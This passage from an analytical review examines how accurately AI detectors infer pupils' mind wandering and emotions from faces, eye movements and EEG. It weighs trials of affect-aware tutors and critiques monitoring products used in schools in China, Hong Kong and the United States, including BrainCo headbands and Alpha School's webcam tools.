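The German result combines a high F1 with an AUC of only 33.2%, which means that the model usually ranked mind-wandering clips below on-task ones. This can happen because F1 depends only on which clips the model flags, while AUC depends on the order of all its scores. When mind wandering is common, a model can get a respectable F1 by flagging most clips, even if its ranking is poor.

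That is only part of the explanation. The model flagged 74% of the mind-wandering clips and 50% of the others. If it flagged every clip that scored above a threshold, every flagged clip would outrank every unflagged one. Among pairs of one mind-wandering clip and one other clip, the model would then have ranked at least 0.74 × 0.50, or 37%, correctly, so an AUC of 33.2% would be impossible. The flags and the AUC must therefore come from different sets of scores. Some software for support vector machines, the type of model used here, calculates yes-or-no answers and probabilities separately, and the two can conflict when there is little data.

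The tests used very little data. The German percentages are consistent with a test on 83 clips, which would have come from about seven people. The Korean percentages are consistent with 171 clips, probably from two people, since the dataset has about 80 clips per person. Results from two people are weak evidence of how a detector would work in a school. None of the 13 kinds of model tested was a large general-purpose video model, which might do better.

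### Brain signals and familiar people

Companies have sold schools headbands that use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. For a Chinese EEG dataset of 14 people watching educational videos, the original researchers reported an AUC of 87.6%. When Bodonhelyi and colleagues tested their own models on people who were not in the training data, the best AUC was 59.1%.

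The two teams also used different models, but the change in the test is the most likely reason for most of the drop. Brain signals vary between people because of skull shape, electrode fit and many other factors. A model trained on someone's recordings can learn what mind wandering looks like in that person. Bodonhelyi and colleagues list five studies that had the same participants in the training and test data.

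A high score on people whose recordings were used in training would matter for a product that first collected labeled recordings from every user. The developers would then need to test the product on recordings from another day, and each pupil would have to answer many thought probes before the headband became useful.

One EEG result on new people was much better, with an AUC of 89.1%. It came from a simple task in which people respond to every digit in a stream except certain ones. The dataset has 291 recordings from 12 people, and the published percentages are consistent with a test on 57 of those recordings, probably from two people. On a larger dataset of 26 people doing the same kind of task, the model with the highest F1 had an AUC of 63.3%. On EEG recorded during real university lectures, the model with the highest F1 had an AUC of 54.6%.

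### Eye movements

The benchmark includes five eye-tracking datasets:

| Dataset | Setting | Best model's F1 | F1 from flagging everything | Best model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodonhelyi and colleagues' own | Laboratory | 66.3% | 64.4% | 67.5% |
| Germany | Laboratory | 54.6% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| New Hampshire | Home, by webcam | 51.1% | 46.2% | 62.2% |
| USA | Home, by webcam | 52.8% | 53.9% | 50.6% |
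| Online | Home | 54.0% | 59.1% | 47.9% |

In three of the five datasets, the models ranked clips clearly better than chance. The New Hampshire result is the most encouraging for ordinary use, because Hutt, Wong and colleagues collected those data with webcams, which most laptops already have (*Webcam-Based Eye Tracking to Detect Mind Wandering and Comprehension Errors*). On the other two home datasets, the models did no better than guessing.

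Webcams also often fail to capture usable data. In a similar study of people reading online, *Using Webcam-Based Eye Tracking during a Learning Task to Understand Neurodivergence*, Jaiyeola, Wong and colleagues discarded about 30% of the recordings because the gaze data were poor or incomplete, or the reader had spent less than a second on the paragraph. According to *Through the Student's Lens*, a study of 15 college students who wore eye-tracking glasses in class, it is still unclear whether eye movements reliably indicate mind wandering in real classrooms.

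Combining signals did not help in the benchmark. On the German dataset, the best model using video, gaze, pulse and skin measurements together had an AUC of 43.9%. The researchers who collected the data had found that combining the signals worked best, so the benchmark result may depend on the test split and the choice of model.

Bodonhelyi and colleagues got higher scores when they trained models on what people did just after reporting mind wandering. On their own eye-tracking data, F1 rose from 66.3% to 77.3%. They suggest that the models detect learners returning to the lesson. However, the mind-wandering clips came from just after a person had answered a probe or pressed a key, and the on-task clips did not. A model could therefore score well by detecting that someone had just responded, but students in an ordinary lesson don't answer probes or press keys to report mind wandering.

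### From a laboratory to a lecture at home

Bühler and colleagues ran a harder and more realistic test. They trained models on videos of 135 American students reading in a laboratory, then applied the models to videos of 15 Korean students watching an hour-long lecture at home.

The model with the best F1 before any adjustment scored 35.2%, compared with about 29% for flagging every clip, and its AUC was 65.8%. This is evidence that some facial signs of mind wandering generalize to new people and places. But the model caught 83% of the mind wandering by flagging about 62% of all clips, and only 22% of its flags were correct. For the models that flagged fewer clips, about 30% of flags were correct, but they missed most of the mind wandering.

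People are not good at this task either. Bühler and colleagues cite a study in which human observers who watched the laboratory videos had an F1 of 40.6%. Mind wandering made up 30% of that dataset, so labeling everything as mind wandering would give an F1 of 46%. The faces may not contain enough information for anyone to do much better.

Accuracy also differed between men and women. In the Korean videos, several models ranked clips clearly better than chance for the eight women but only barely better for the seven men. This could be a coincidence with so few people, but the models also did better on women in most of the laboratory tests. Women reported more mind wandering in the training data, so the models had more examples to learn from.

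### Neurodivergent learners

Mind wandering may look different in people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), autism or dyslexia, but very few datasets can be used to test this. Bodonhelyi and colleagues left neurodivergent participants out of the New Hampshire and USA data to keep the comparison consistent, so their results for those datasets do not cover the pupils a school might most want to help. Their paper describes one earlier study in which models tailored to particular groups of learners were more accurate.

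Jaiyeola and colleagues tested whether a model could identify neurodivergent readers from webcam gaze. About half of their 354 readers said they were neurodivergent. The model's AUC was 0.60 for neurodivergence in general and between 0.53 and 0.61 for particular diagnoses. The groups' reading patterns therefore overlap heavily, and the researchers warn against using the results to diagnose or single out anyone. The study did not test whether a mind-wandering detector makes more mistakes about neurodivergent readers. A developer would have to check that with thought probes answered by those readers.

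### What a teacher would see in a class of 30

Suppose a teacher with a class of 30 has a detector as good as the best one for the Korean videos, which had a precision of 35.4% and a recall of 53.5%. If a quarter of the pupils are mind wandering at any moment, as in that test, that is 7.5 pupils on average.

Each time the software checks the class, it flags about four of the seven or eight pupils whose minds are wandering, and about seven of the 22 or 23 who are paying attention. About 36% of the 11 names the teacher sees are therefore right. Picking pupils at random would be right 25% of the time, so the software is a small improvement.

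If the software checks once a minute during a 45-minute lesson, it produces about 510 flags, about 330 of them false. It would flag a pupil who paid attention throughout about 15 times, and one who daydreamed throughout about 24 times.

In a more attentive class, with only three of the 30 pupils mind wandering, only about 15% of the flags would be right.

Those totals for single pupils are only valid if mistakes are equally likely for every pupil, and they probably aren't. The system could misread a pupil with heavy eyelids or a seat by a bright window at every check. Adding up the flags over a term would not remove this error, and would make the teacher more confident in the wrong result.

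### Averages over many learners

Bühler and colleagues found that their models were better at estimating how often a person's mind wandered than at detecting it at a given moment. In the laboratory data, the share of each person's clips that a model flagged as mind wandering correlated at 0.58 with the share that the person reported. For the Korean students, the correlation was 0.48, and it rose to 0.80 when the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging a clip. That last correlation is strong, but it comes from 15 people, and a threshold that works well for one small group may not suit another.

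A more promising use is to find the parts of a course where many students drift off, so that the lecturer can improve them. This doesn't require identifying anyone. But if mind wandering rose from 25% of students in one part of a lecture to 40% in another, the share flagged by the detector from the class of 30 would rise only from 38% to 41%, because it also flags a third of the attentive students. To distinguish that rise from chance, a researcher would need readings for each part from about 2,000 students, which an online course might have but a school class would not.

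As with the scowling audiences, the comparison can also mislead if the two parts differ in other ways, such as students looking down to copy a diagram in only one of them.

If students answer accurately, giving a thought probe to about 80 of them in each part would detect the same difference as reliably as 2,000 readings from the software. The probes interrupt the lecture, but each student would need to answer only one.

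## Trials of tutors that respond to inferred attention and emotion

A detector that is often wrong could still be useful if students learn more when software acts on its estimates. Software that changes how it teaches according to the learner's inferred emotion or attention is called an affect-aware tutor. Researchers have run controlled trials of such tutors since about 2010.

### Separating the inference from the response

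These tutors repeatedly estimate a student's attention or emotion and respond to the estimate. For example, while a student listens to an animated tutor explain diffusion, a detector estimates from her eye movements how likely it is that her mind is wandering. If the estimate is high, the tutor repeats the last point or asks a question about it. The detector then makes new estimates, and the tutor responds again if they stay high.

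If students learn more from this tutor than from an ordinary one, the detector may not be the reason, because repetition and questions help people learn whether or not their minds have wandered. Even a false signal can help. *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of affect-aware tutors by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, describes an experiment in which learners heard a heartbeat that was supposedly their own. They did better on difficult questions than learners who heard nothing, and it made no difference whether the heartbeat was fast or normal.

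A fair control therefore gives other students the same responses at moments unrelated to their own state. The tutor can pick those moments at random or copy them from another student. Researchers call the second method a yoked control. If one student gets questions after sections 3, 7 and 8, her yoked partner gets them after the same sections, whether or not she is paying attention. Comparing these students with another group that gets no responses shows whether the interruptions do harm.

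### Encouragement and extra explanations

AutoTutor teaches subjects such as physics and computer literacy through conversation. One version inferred boredom, confusion and frustration from the student's face, posture and replies. It responded with sympathetic remarks, for example that the material could be dull, and with a matching expression and tone of voice. *A Time for Emoting* (D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues, 2010) compared this version with the ordinary AutoTutor.

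The 84 learners each had two 30-minute sessions. According to the review by D'Mello and colleagues, the new version helped learners who knew little about the subject, but only in the second session. In the first session, it was less effective than the ordinary version for learners who knew more. No group heard the same remarks at random, so the trial cannot show whether tying the remarks to signs of boredom or confusion made a difference.

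Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011), in *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, used a better control in their trial of a physics tutor that listened for uncertainty in students' voices and wording. When a student gave a correct answer but sounded unsure, the tutor explained the point further. The trial had 72 students in three groups. One group got these explanations, one got them after randomly chosen answers, and one got none. The first group learned slightly more on average, but the difference was significant only for some of the students.

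Forbes-Riley and Litman attribute much of the shortfall to detection errors, which led the tutor to give fewer explanations than planned. Students who got more explanations learned more. But the tutor gave them only after correct answers, so stronger students had more chances to receive them.

A later version also inferred disengagement. After a disengaged wrong answer, it gave a short tip and an easier question. Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014), in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System that Detects and Adapts to User Affective States*, tested it with 67 college students. The table shows the average share of the possible improvement that students achieved between a test before the lessons and one after, with the number of students in brackets:

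| The tutor responds to | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 38.7% (11) | 54.6% (11) | 46.6% (22) |
| Disengagement | 62.2% (10) | 40.6% (12) | 51.4% (22) |
| Disengagement and uncertainty | 58.8% (7) | 47.5% (16) | 53.2% (23) |

Across all participants, the differences were not significant. Men learned significantly more when the tutor responded to disengagement, by about 1.1 standard deviations, but there were so few men that the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 43 percentage points. Women learned less on average with both adaptive versions. That could be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out real harm.

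An earlier experiment, reported in *A user modeling-based performance analysis* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2009), found a benefit only for women. A hidden person detected when students were uncertain, and the tutor responded only to uncertainty. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tutors responded to different states, but they are a poor basis for designing separate tutors for men and women.

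### Responses to wandering attention

GazeTutor used an eye tracker to infer when students had stopped paying attention. It then told them to look at the tutor or an important picture, and repeated what they might have missed. In a trial, 48 students each used the tutor with and without these responses. They scored higher on questions that required deeper reasoning when the tutor responded to their gaze. Students with high scholastic aptitude benefited most, while those with low aptitude learned somewhat less with the responses than without them.

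The ordinary version did not repeat material at other times, so the repetition alone could explain the gain. The detection was also crude, because GazeTutor treated five seconds without a valid gaze reading as inattention. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues point out in *Breaking out of the Lab* that this would include a student who closed their eyes to concentrate on the spoken lesson.

Later trials used detectors trained on students' reports of mind wandering. In D'Mello, Mills and colleagues' *Zone out no more*, students whom the detector flagged as mind wandering while reading had to answer a multiple-choice question and could reread the page if they got it wrong. Overall, they did no better than paired students who were questioned at the same points regardless of their own attention, and some said they had only skimmed the page for the answer.

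In *Eye-Mind reader* (Mills, Gregg and colleagues, 2020), college students read part of an 1895 book about soap bubbles, chosen partly because its subject was dull. If a detector estimated that a student's mind had wandered during a section, the student had to explain that section's main idea in their own words rather than just recall a fact. A program scored the explanation by comparing it with model answers, and students with low scores usually had to reread the section and try again. Yoked partners got the same questions and rereading in the same places, regardless of their own attention.

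Mills and colleagues analyzed 35 pairs. They tested everyone right after the reading and again a week later, with different questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first for all test questions and then only for those about material from each pair's first interruption onward:

| Test | All: detector group | All: yoked group | Later material: detector group | Later material: yoked group |
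|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, same day | 68.7 | 69.8 | 70.6 | 73.1 |
| Inferences, same day | 47.2 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| Facts, a week later | 55.9 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 52.2 |
| Inferences, a week later | 43.6 | 39.4 | 44.9 | 38.9 |

Across all questions, none of the differences was significant. Mills and colleagues then left out the 19% of questions that covered earlier material, because both students in a pair had read it without interruption. On the remaining questions, the detector group did significantly better after a week, by 0.35 standard deviations for facts and 0.31 for inferences.

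Leaving those questions out is reasonable, since the detector could not have affected the answers. But the averages imply that the yoked group did about 10 percentage points better on the omitted fact questions in the later test. The two groups had been treated identically up to that point, so luck alone could produce a large gap on a small set of questions. This makes the 6-point advantages on the remaining questions less impressive than they look.

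The yoked control left a second difference between the groups. Students in the detector group reread a section when their own explanation was poor, while their partners reread it when the student they were paired with had explained it poorly, even if their own explanation was good. The benefit after a week could have come from matching the rereading to the student's answer, which doesn't require an eye tracker.

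The students' first explanations check the detector more directly. If the detector had found sections that students missed, the detector group should have explained those sections worse at first than their partners, whom the system interrupted regardless of attention. The two groups' average scores were almost the same, 0.50 and 0.49 out of 1. The estimated likelihood of mind wandering did not predict the scores either, although the scoring program was rough enough to hide a small effect.

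Hutt and colleagues tried a gentler response in high school biology classes, using eye trackers that cost about $100. When their tutor, Guru, inferred mind wandering, it repeated a point or asked a question, sometimes using the pupil's name. *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms*, by Hutt, D'Mello and colleagues, reports that the detector had an F1 of 0.40 in a live test, compared with 0.24 for chance.

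In the first classroom study, the average estimated likelihood of mind wandering fell from 0.60 just before the tutor responded to 0.10 just after. This drop is weak evidence that the responses worked. The tutor usually responded when the estimate was unusually high, so it would probably have fallen anyway.

The second study was a better test because it had 184 pupils, and its control groups included pupils who received responses at random times and pupils who received none. Hutt and colleagues found no significant difference in learning between the groups right after the lessons. Three weeks later, pupils who had known little beforehand remembered more than similar pupils in the control groups, but only from lessons in which the tutor had responded exactly once.

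That result comes from only part of the experimental group. The researchers excluded the 155 lessons, out of 327, in which the tutor did not respond, and divided the rest into lessons with one response and lessons with more. The number of responses depended on each pupil's eye movements, so pupils who received exactly one may have differed from the control pupils in other ways. The researchers recorded eye movements in all three groups, so they could have compared these pupils with control pupils whom the detector would also have flagged once.

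Both trials found a benefit only on the delayed test, perhaps because stronger memories show only once people start to forget. But in both trials, the benefit depends on which questions or lessons the researchers counted.

Most of the other gains were limited to particular groups of learners. D'Mello and colleagues conclude in their review that tutors should tailor their responses to the individual. These gains could also be due to chance. If a trial compares two subgroups on four independent outcomes, at least one of the eight results will be significant about a third of the time even if the tutor has no effect. The benefit for learners with little prior knowledge is more credible than the others because it appeared with both AutoTutor and Guru, although GazeTutor helped high-aptitude learners most.

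### Learning and liking

Students don't necessarily learn more from the tutor they prefer. In the 2009 experiment by Forbes-Riley and Litman, students with less expertise learned most from one adaptive version but preferred another. The review by D'Mello and colleagues describes a trial of motivational messages with 80 learners, who liked the adaptive tutor better but did not learn more from it. Students using GazeTutor scored higher on the harder questions but did not report more motivation or engagement. Guru's responses did not make pupils more interested in the lesson either.

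A company that reports only user satisfaction has therefore not shown that its tutor improves learning. Enjoyment may still matter if it keeps students using a tutor for months, but these trials were too short to test that.

### Tutors built on language models

The tutors in these trials used prepared remarks, questions and explanations. A tutor built on a large language model can respond to exactly what the student wrote, and can infer confusion or frustration from the same message. It may well respond better than the older tutors, but few trials, if any, seem to have compared such a tutor with a fair control and measured learning so far. The 2025 test of MathBuddy, in which learners corrected the tutor's emotion labels, measured how well it identified emotions.

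The research on mind wandering has the same gap. In their April 2026 review, Bodonhelyi and colleagues note that the relationship between a detector's accuracy and students' comprehension has not been studied enough. Their discussion of learning outcomes includes only one intervention trial, the one by Mills and colleagues.

Researchers could easily set up a fair test of whether inferring emotion improves a tutor. The tutor would respond to each student's own inferred emotion in one group, and to an emotion inferred from a different student in the other. If both groups learned equally well, the emotion inference would have added nothing, even if the tutor taught well.

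### When a weak detector is good enough

Whether a response helps on average depends on what it costs when the detector is wrong. Let p be the detector's precision, b the benefit to a student whose mind really was wandering, and c the cost to one who was paying attention. The average effect of a response is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p is greater than c / (b + c). A response that does little harm when a flag is false can therefore help even if most flags are false.

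Take the best detector for the Korean lecture videos, which had a precision of 35.4% when a quarter of the clips showed mind wandering. Suppose that a response saves a student with a wandering mind the equivalent of two minutes of missed lesson. Repeating a sentence might cost an attentive student 10 seconds, while switching to easier exercises might cost three minutes of useful work:

| Response | Precision needed to break even | Average effect with the detector | Average effect at random |
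|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a sentence | 8% | 36 seconds gained | 23 seconds gained |
| Switch to easier exercises | 60% | 74 seconds lost | 105 seconds lost |

Repeating a sentence helps even when done at random, and the detector adds only about 13 seconds per response, or a little over a minute in a lesson with five responses. Even if the detector works, a trial with a few dozen students per group would probably miss a benefit that small.

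The easier exercises reduce learning on average, but less when the tutor assigns them using the detector than when it assigns them at random. If a trial compared this tutor only with random assignment, the tutor would look successful because its students would learn more than the control group, even though they would have learned still more without the easier exercises.

Hutt and colleagues designed Guru's responses to "fail soft", meaning that a mistaken one should do little harm. The tutor finished its sentence before responding and waited at least 90 seconds between responses. Early testers had sometimes found the responses abrupt, so the researchers reworded them and added a pause.

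Lowering the difficulty is riskier because the mistake can persist. If a tutor repeatedly mistakes a pupil's concentration for frustration and gives her easier problems, she may get them all right without a chance to show that she could do harder ones.

### Alerts for a human teacher

Software can also alert a teacher, who decides how to respond. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose pupils are working with an AI tutor. The teacher sees symbols above pupils' heads, such as a red question mark over someone who seems unlikely to master a skill without help. The teacher can also open a list of the pupil's recent errors, which teachers often used to question the software's diagnosis.

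The trial involved 343 middle school pupils in 18 classes, who spent two lessons solving equations with the tutor. The researchers randomly assigned each class to a teacher with the full glasses, a teacher with glasses that showed only pupils' screens, or a teacher without glasses. Pupils whose teachers had the full glasses learned more than those in either other group. The screen-only glasses were a useful control because pupils may work harder when they know a teacher can see what they are doing. Tes, an education magazine, reports that pupils were less likely to game the software even when their teachers wore these basic glasses.

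According to Tes, the full glasses also led teachers to spend more time with pupils who had started with lower scores. This is a plausible reason for the gain. But because no teacher received random alerts, the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the accuracy of the alerts and how much came from prompting teachers to visit pupils they might otherwise have overlooked.

A false alert does relatively little harm here, though another pupil might have to wait. In the pilot studies, the teacher's visits to a pupil lasted about 24 seconds on average, and the teacher could find out what was happening. In one case, Lumilo flagged a seventh grader as possibly off task. The teacher knew this was unusual and asked how the pupil was feeling. The pupil had just been through a breakup, and the teacher offered them a day off from mathematics.

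Lumilo inferred only that a pupil might be off task, based on the pupil's actions in the software. Its success is therefore good evidence for alerts based on pupils' work, but not for alerts based on a camera's estimate of boredom or sadness.

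## Attention and emotion monitoring in schools

Journalists, companies and software developers have supplied most of the evidence about monitoring in ordinary schools. Their accounts describe what a system recorded, who saw the scores and how pupils reacted, but seldom include a test of whether the scores were right.

### Cameras in Chinese classrooms

Reuters' *AI cameras in Chinese school detect sleepy students* (2018) describes cameras that Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, in eastern China, installed to check whether pupils were paying attention. Hikvision, the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment, supplied the system. According to Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019), it sorted pupils' behavior into six categories (reading, writing, listening, standing up, raising a hand and lying on the desk) and their facial expressions into seven (neutral,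 happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared and surprised). A screen on the classroom wall showed each pupil's score, and a huge screen in the hallway showed the attention level of every class so that the whole school could compare them.

None of the seven expressions is attentive, bored or confused. Somebody had to decide how much a sad or surprised face should count toward a score, and the research on faces offers no basis for that decision. The behavior categories are ambiguous too. He Shanyun, who teaches education at Zhejiang University, told Sixth Tone that a pupil with his head on the desk might be looking for a pen, and that two pupils talking might be discussing the teacher's question.

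The school's principal compared the system to a teaching assistant and expected it to raise standards. IPVM's *Los Angeles Times Criticize Hikvision's Classroom Behavior Management System* quotes the newspaper's description of the system as unproven. Hikvision did not respond to the newspaper's requests for an interview.

One pupil told Sixth Tone that he and his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn, because everyone could see the scores. They spent lessons concentrating on staying awake, and at break they collapsed on their desks and slept. The reporter Louise Moon mentions another pupil who did not dare let his mind wander. Pupils who stop yawning will look more attentive whether or not they are learning more.

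By April 2019, the school had stopped scoring facial expressions but was still using the cameras. Its vice principal told Sixth Tone that pupils would now lose points only for lying on the desk. Anyone watching the video can check whether a pupil is lying on the desk, but not whether the pupil is bored, ill or short of sleep.

Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing used a rival product, Hanwang Education's Class Care System, without telling its pupils. A teacher there said the school wanted to avoid objections from pupils and parents. A Hanwang manager had promised that the system would not run without pupils' consent, but one of the company's technicians said it was up to the school to ask. Teachers occasionally looked at the weekly reports, which were mostly numbers, and wanted to know what the numbers meant. The principal thought the system was not very useful. He had accepted it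 because it was free and a former pupil who worked at the company wanted to experiment.

The technician was proud that Hanwang's camera checked the class once a second, or 2,400 times in a 40-minute lesson, while Hikvision's checked it 80 times. But checking more often doesn't help if the software mistakes a pupil's note-taking for inattention, because it will repeat the same mistake.

In response to the worry that pupils would only act attentive, Hanwang's Zhang Haopeng said he would respect anyone who could pretend to listen for eight hours a day, and that the pretense might become a habit. He was defending the cameras as a form of discipline, but also conceding that a pupil could score well without listening.

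### BrainCo's headbands

BrainCo, a company with offices in the United States and China, makes a headband that measures electrical activity in the brain and converts it into an attention score. A light on the front is blue if the wearer is supposedly relaxed, yellow if focused and red if very focused, according to Abacus.

A primary school in Jinhua received 50 of the headbands as a donation in 2018. A company representative said pupils wore them for 30 minutes twice a week, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese primary school halts trial of device that monitors pupils’ brainwaves*. Quartz reported that one display showed pupils' attention levels to the whole class as rockets flying across a screen. At another school, in Hangzhou, teachers could follow each pupil's attention on an app, and a dashboard showed the three most attentive pupils at the end of the lesson, according to Rappler.

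The South China Morning Post reported that BrainCo insisted teachers could not see individual pupils' data. The company may have been referring only to the school in Jinhua. Even so, anyone in a classroom can see a colored light on a pupil's forehead.

The Jinhua school announced that the headbands had improved pupils' concentration, according to Sixth Tone. One of its teachers told The Irish Times that pupils concentrate more than usual because the data go to the teacher. If that is right, a headband with a broken sensor might have improved concentration just as much, as long as the pupils believed it worked. The school could have tested this by giving half the class headbands that showed random scores, then comparing the two halves on an ordinary quiz.

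Some of the pupils told The Wall Street Journal that the headbands had helped them get nearly perfect marks, while others found them distracting and uncomfortable. One said that at first "it felt like they were controlling us".

The newspaper's report caused an outcry in China, and on October 31, 2019 the local authorities ordered the Jinhua school to suspend the headbands, although an education official said that parents and teachers had been positive about them. The suspension is therefore evidence of public opposition, not of a failed accuracy test. According to *School stops using brain monitors for students* (Ma, 2019), BrainCo replied that it meant the headbands to build concentration rather than monitor thoughts. But a device that trains concentration by showing pupils an attention score still needs an accurate score. BrainCo's software could be better than the EEG models that Bodonhelyi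 and colleagues tested on real lectures, but a school would need to test it on its own pupils to know.

### 4 Little Trees in Hong Kong

4 Little Trees is a learning platform where pupils do homework and tests while a camera tracks points on their faces. The software infers emotions such as happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also records pupils' marks and how long they take to answer, forecasts their grades and chooses exercises to fill gaps in their knowledge. CNN (2021) reported that the number of Hong Kong schools using it had grown from 34 to 83 in a year, as lessons moved online during the pandemic.

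Viola Lam, who founded the company behind it, told CNN that the emotion recognition was 85% accurate in Hong Kong. That figure means little without knowing what counted as a correct answer and how many of the test faces were neutral, as children's faces probably are during most homework. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, told CNN that software could identify simple emotions up to 90% of the time in very good conditions. For irritation, enthusiasm or anxiety, which are closer to what a teacher would want to know about, she said 60% or 70% was a more realistic hope.

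Ka Tim Chu, a vice principal who used the platform, liked that it could watch every pupil in a large class. He also said it saved him work by creating and marking personalized tests, which doesn't require a camera.

Mind Matters' *AI Prof Sounds Alarm* quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote in *Nature* in 2021 that companies were using the pandemic to push unproven tools into schools, and gave 4 Little Trees as an example. Lam told CNN that the system stored facial muscle data, not video, and that she trained it on faces that matched the pupils' demographics. Those are reasonable steps for privacy and fairness, but they don't show that the system can tell what a pupil feels from her facial expression.

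Hong Kong schools were still trying other sensors in 2025. Pupils at the Aoi Pui School, which teaches children with special educational needs, wore an "emotion wristband", according to China Daily (2025).

### Intel's software for video lessons

In April 2022, the news site Protocol reported that Intel and Classroom Technologies, which makes Class, teaching software that works with Zoom, planned to test a program that would tell teachers when students looked bored or confused. To train it, psychologists had labeled the emotions they could detect in videos of students in class, according to Privacy International's *Psychologist-trained emotion detection software*. Videos of real lessons are better training material than posed photographs, but the program still learned from observers' judgments of how students felt, which may differ from how they actually felt.

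Intel kept a label if two of three psychologists agreed on it, according to Klemchuk's *The Privacy Implications of Intel’s Classroom AI*. This is a weak filter, because if three people picked at random from three labels, at least two would agree 78% of the time. The psychologists surely did better than chance, but the rule does not show by how much.

Windows Central's *Intel working on AI that detects students' emotions in virtual classrooms* (2022) reports that Sinem Aslan, a research scientist at Intel, told critics the company did not want the technology to be a surveillance system. The two companies also said they wanted to improve lessons, not to judge or penalize students. The project was only a plan when it became public. According to Protocol's text in the AI Incident Database, Michael Chasen, who ran Classroom Technologies, expected one of its college customers to evaluate the program,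 and it was not yet clear how Class would use the results.

### Looking away during an exam

Remote proctoring software watches students through a webcam while they take an exam at home. Some products estimate where a student is looking and flag long or frequent glances away from the screen for an instructor to review. American schools used this software much more during the pandemic, but by 2022 some were dropping it after heavy criticism, according to TechRadar.

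These products treat a glance away as possible cheating, whereas classroom software treats it as inattention. Neither accounts for the ordinary reasons people look away. Like the learners in Chandran and colleagues' study of an online physics lesson, an exam candidate who looks away may still be working, for example on scratch paper.

Suppose 200 students take an exam and four of them consult hidden notes. If the software flags three of the four, and also 10% of the honest students, it will flag about 23 people, about 20 of them honest. An instructor can watch the clips, but if the notes are outside the picture, a student reading them looks the same as one who is thinking. A student who has taped notes to the edge of the screen hardly needs to look away. A false flag also does much more harm here than in tutoring, where the program might just repeat a sentence, because it can lead to an accusation.

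### An owl that rewards attention

MorphCast sells emotion-recognition software and has supplied it for a program that monitors children's attention. MorphCast's *A-dapt*, the company's page on the program, describes Focus Pocus, a digital owl that watches a child's face during on-screen lessons, offers encouragement, and rewards attention and positivity.

MorphCast's attention score depends on whether the face is in view, the position of the head, and "other emotional and mood behavior", according to its website. A child could lose points by leaning out of view to pick up a pencil, or gain them by staring at the screen and smiling without following the lesson. MorphCast claims that the owl significantly improved children's focus but gives no measurements, so it is unclear whether the children concentrated better or only faced the camera more. The company presents Focus Pocus as a finished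 product, mainly for learning at home, where parents give it camera access. MorphCast does not name a school that uses the product.

### Alpha School

The best-documented recent case is Alpha School, a chain of American private schools where pupils learn core subjects from software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides motivate them but do not normally teach those subjects. Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026) reports that the chain planned to grow from a dozen campuses to about 50 in the 2026 school year.

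StudyReel, one of the monitoring tools used at Alpha School, records the webcam, microphone and screen continuously until the pupil signs off. 2hr Learning's *StudyReel Setup Guide* warns that removing the tool will interfere with the learning software, so a family cannot easily opt out. Alpha later moved its pupils to a new platform, TimeBack, which the school's *Introducing TimeBack* described as still in beta. TimeBack measures how long a pupil pays attention by recording live video, according to Getting Smart's *So you can “Finish School” in 2 Hours a Day, Then What?* (2025).

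TimeBack's developers published unusually detailed test results in Trilogy's *Release Notes* (2025). They call unwanted behaviors "antipatterns" and detect some of them by having Google's Gemini analyze short video segments. They score the detectors against videos annotated by people. By September 26, 2025, precision and recall were both 70% for detecting when pupils looked away from the screen, and the same for detecting when they left their seats. The detectors were running in the app, with a dashboard called "Wastemeter". Accuracy was 96% to 98% for detecting on-screen material unrelated to learning.

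An empty seat should be one of the easiest things to detect in a webcam video. In June, the developers had reported an F1 of 92% for it. The lower figure came after they revised their definitions, videos and scoring rules, so the detector did not necessarily get worse, but the difference shows how much a published score depends on the test used.

The developers also removed the sound from ten videos. Recall fell by 28.9%, and the category that depended most on sound was "eyes off screen". The model was probably using voices or other noises as well as the pupil's eyes. That could make it better at detecting pupils who chat, but worse in a noisy room.

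A precision of 70% means three flags in ten are wrong, and even a correct flag shows only that a pupil was looking away. If Alpha's pupils were still working for 90% of the time they looked away, as in the physics lesson, about 7 flags in 100 would mark a pupil who was both looking away and off task. Children doing exercises on a laptop may have fewer good reasons to look away than people taking notes, so the real figure could be much higher. The developers could find out by asking pupils what they were doing.

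AE Studio, a contractor that worked on monitoring for Alpha, reports better numbers. Its *Vision Processors* advertises F1 scores of 90% to 98% on "key behavioral events". The near-perfect score for spotting video games comes from only 15 events, and even a detector that caught all 15 might miss about one in five in the long run. The F1 score was about 84% for deciding whether a pupil's screen showed something unrelated to learning, which takes more judgment. The listed results may well be accurate, but nearly all of them measure what was on the screen or whether the pupil was in the seat, rather than attention.

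WIRED reported that Alpha School tracked pupils' screens, keyboards and eye movements, and that webcam monitoring extended into their bedrooms by default, according to terryu's *Five Stories Buried in WIRED’s Bombshell Alpha School Investigation*. Alpha says that WIRED's article was inaccurate and misleading. The news site 404 Media reported that Alpha had stored videos of pupils in an online folder open to anyone with the link, according to Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*.

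Parents describe more pressure from targets in general than from the camera. Serfaty, Gaudino and Robertson report in *'What if I told you this school had no teachers?'* that some parents at Alpha's school in Brownsville, Texas, complained in 2023 that their children were staying up late or logging extra hours to raise their daily metrics. One mother said her daughters met their targets but were behind when they moved to a public school. Another said her three children were thriving and that changes to the apps had since reduced the stress. Alpha replied that the Brownsville program of those years bears no resemblance to its schools today.

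### Grades and the accuracy of the sensor

A few interviews can establish that something happens, such as pupils holding back yawns when a camera scores them, but not how common it is. Reporters spoke to few pupils, some of them anonymous. Pupils with a complaint may also be more willing to talk, while principals and companies have reasons to report success.

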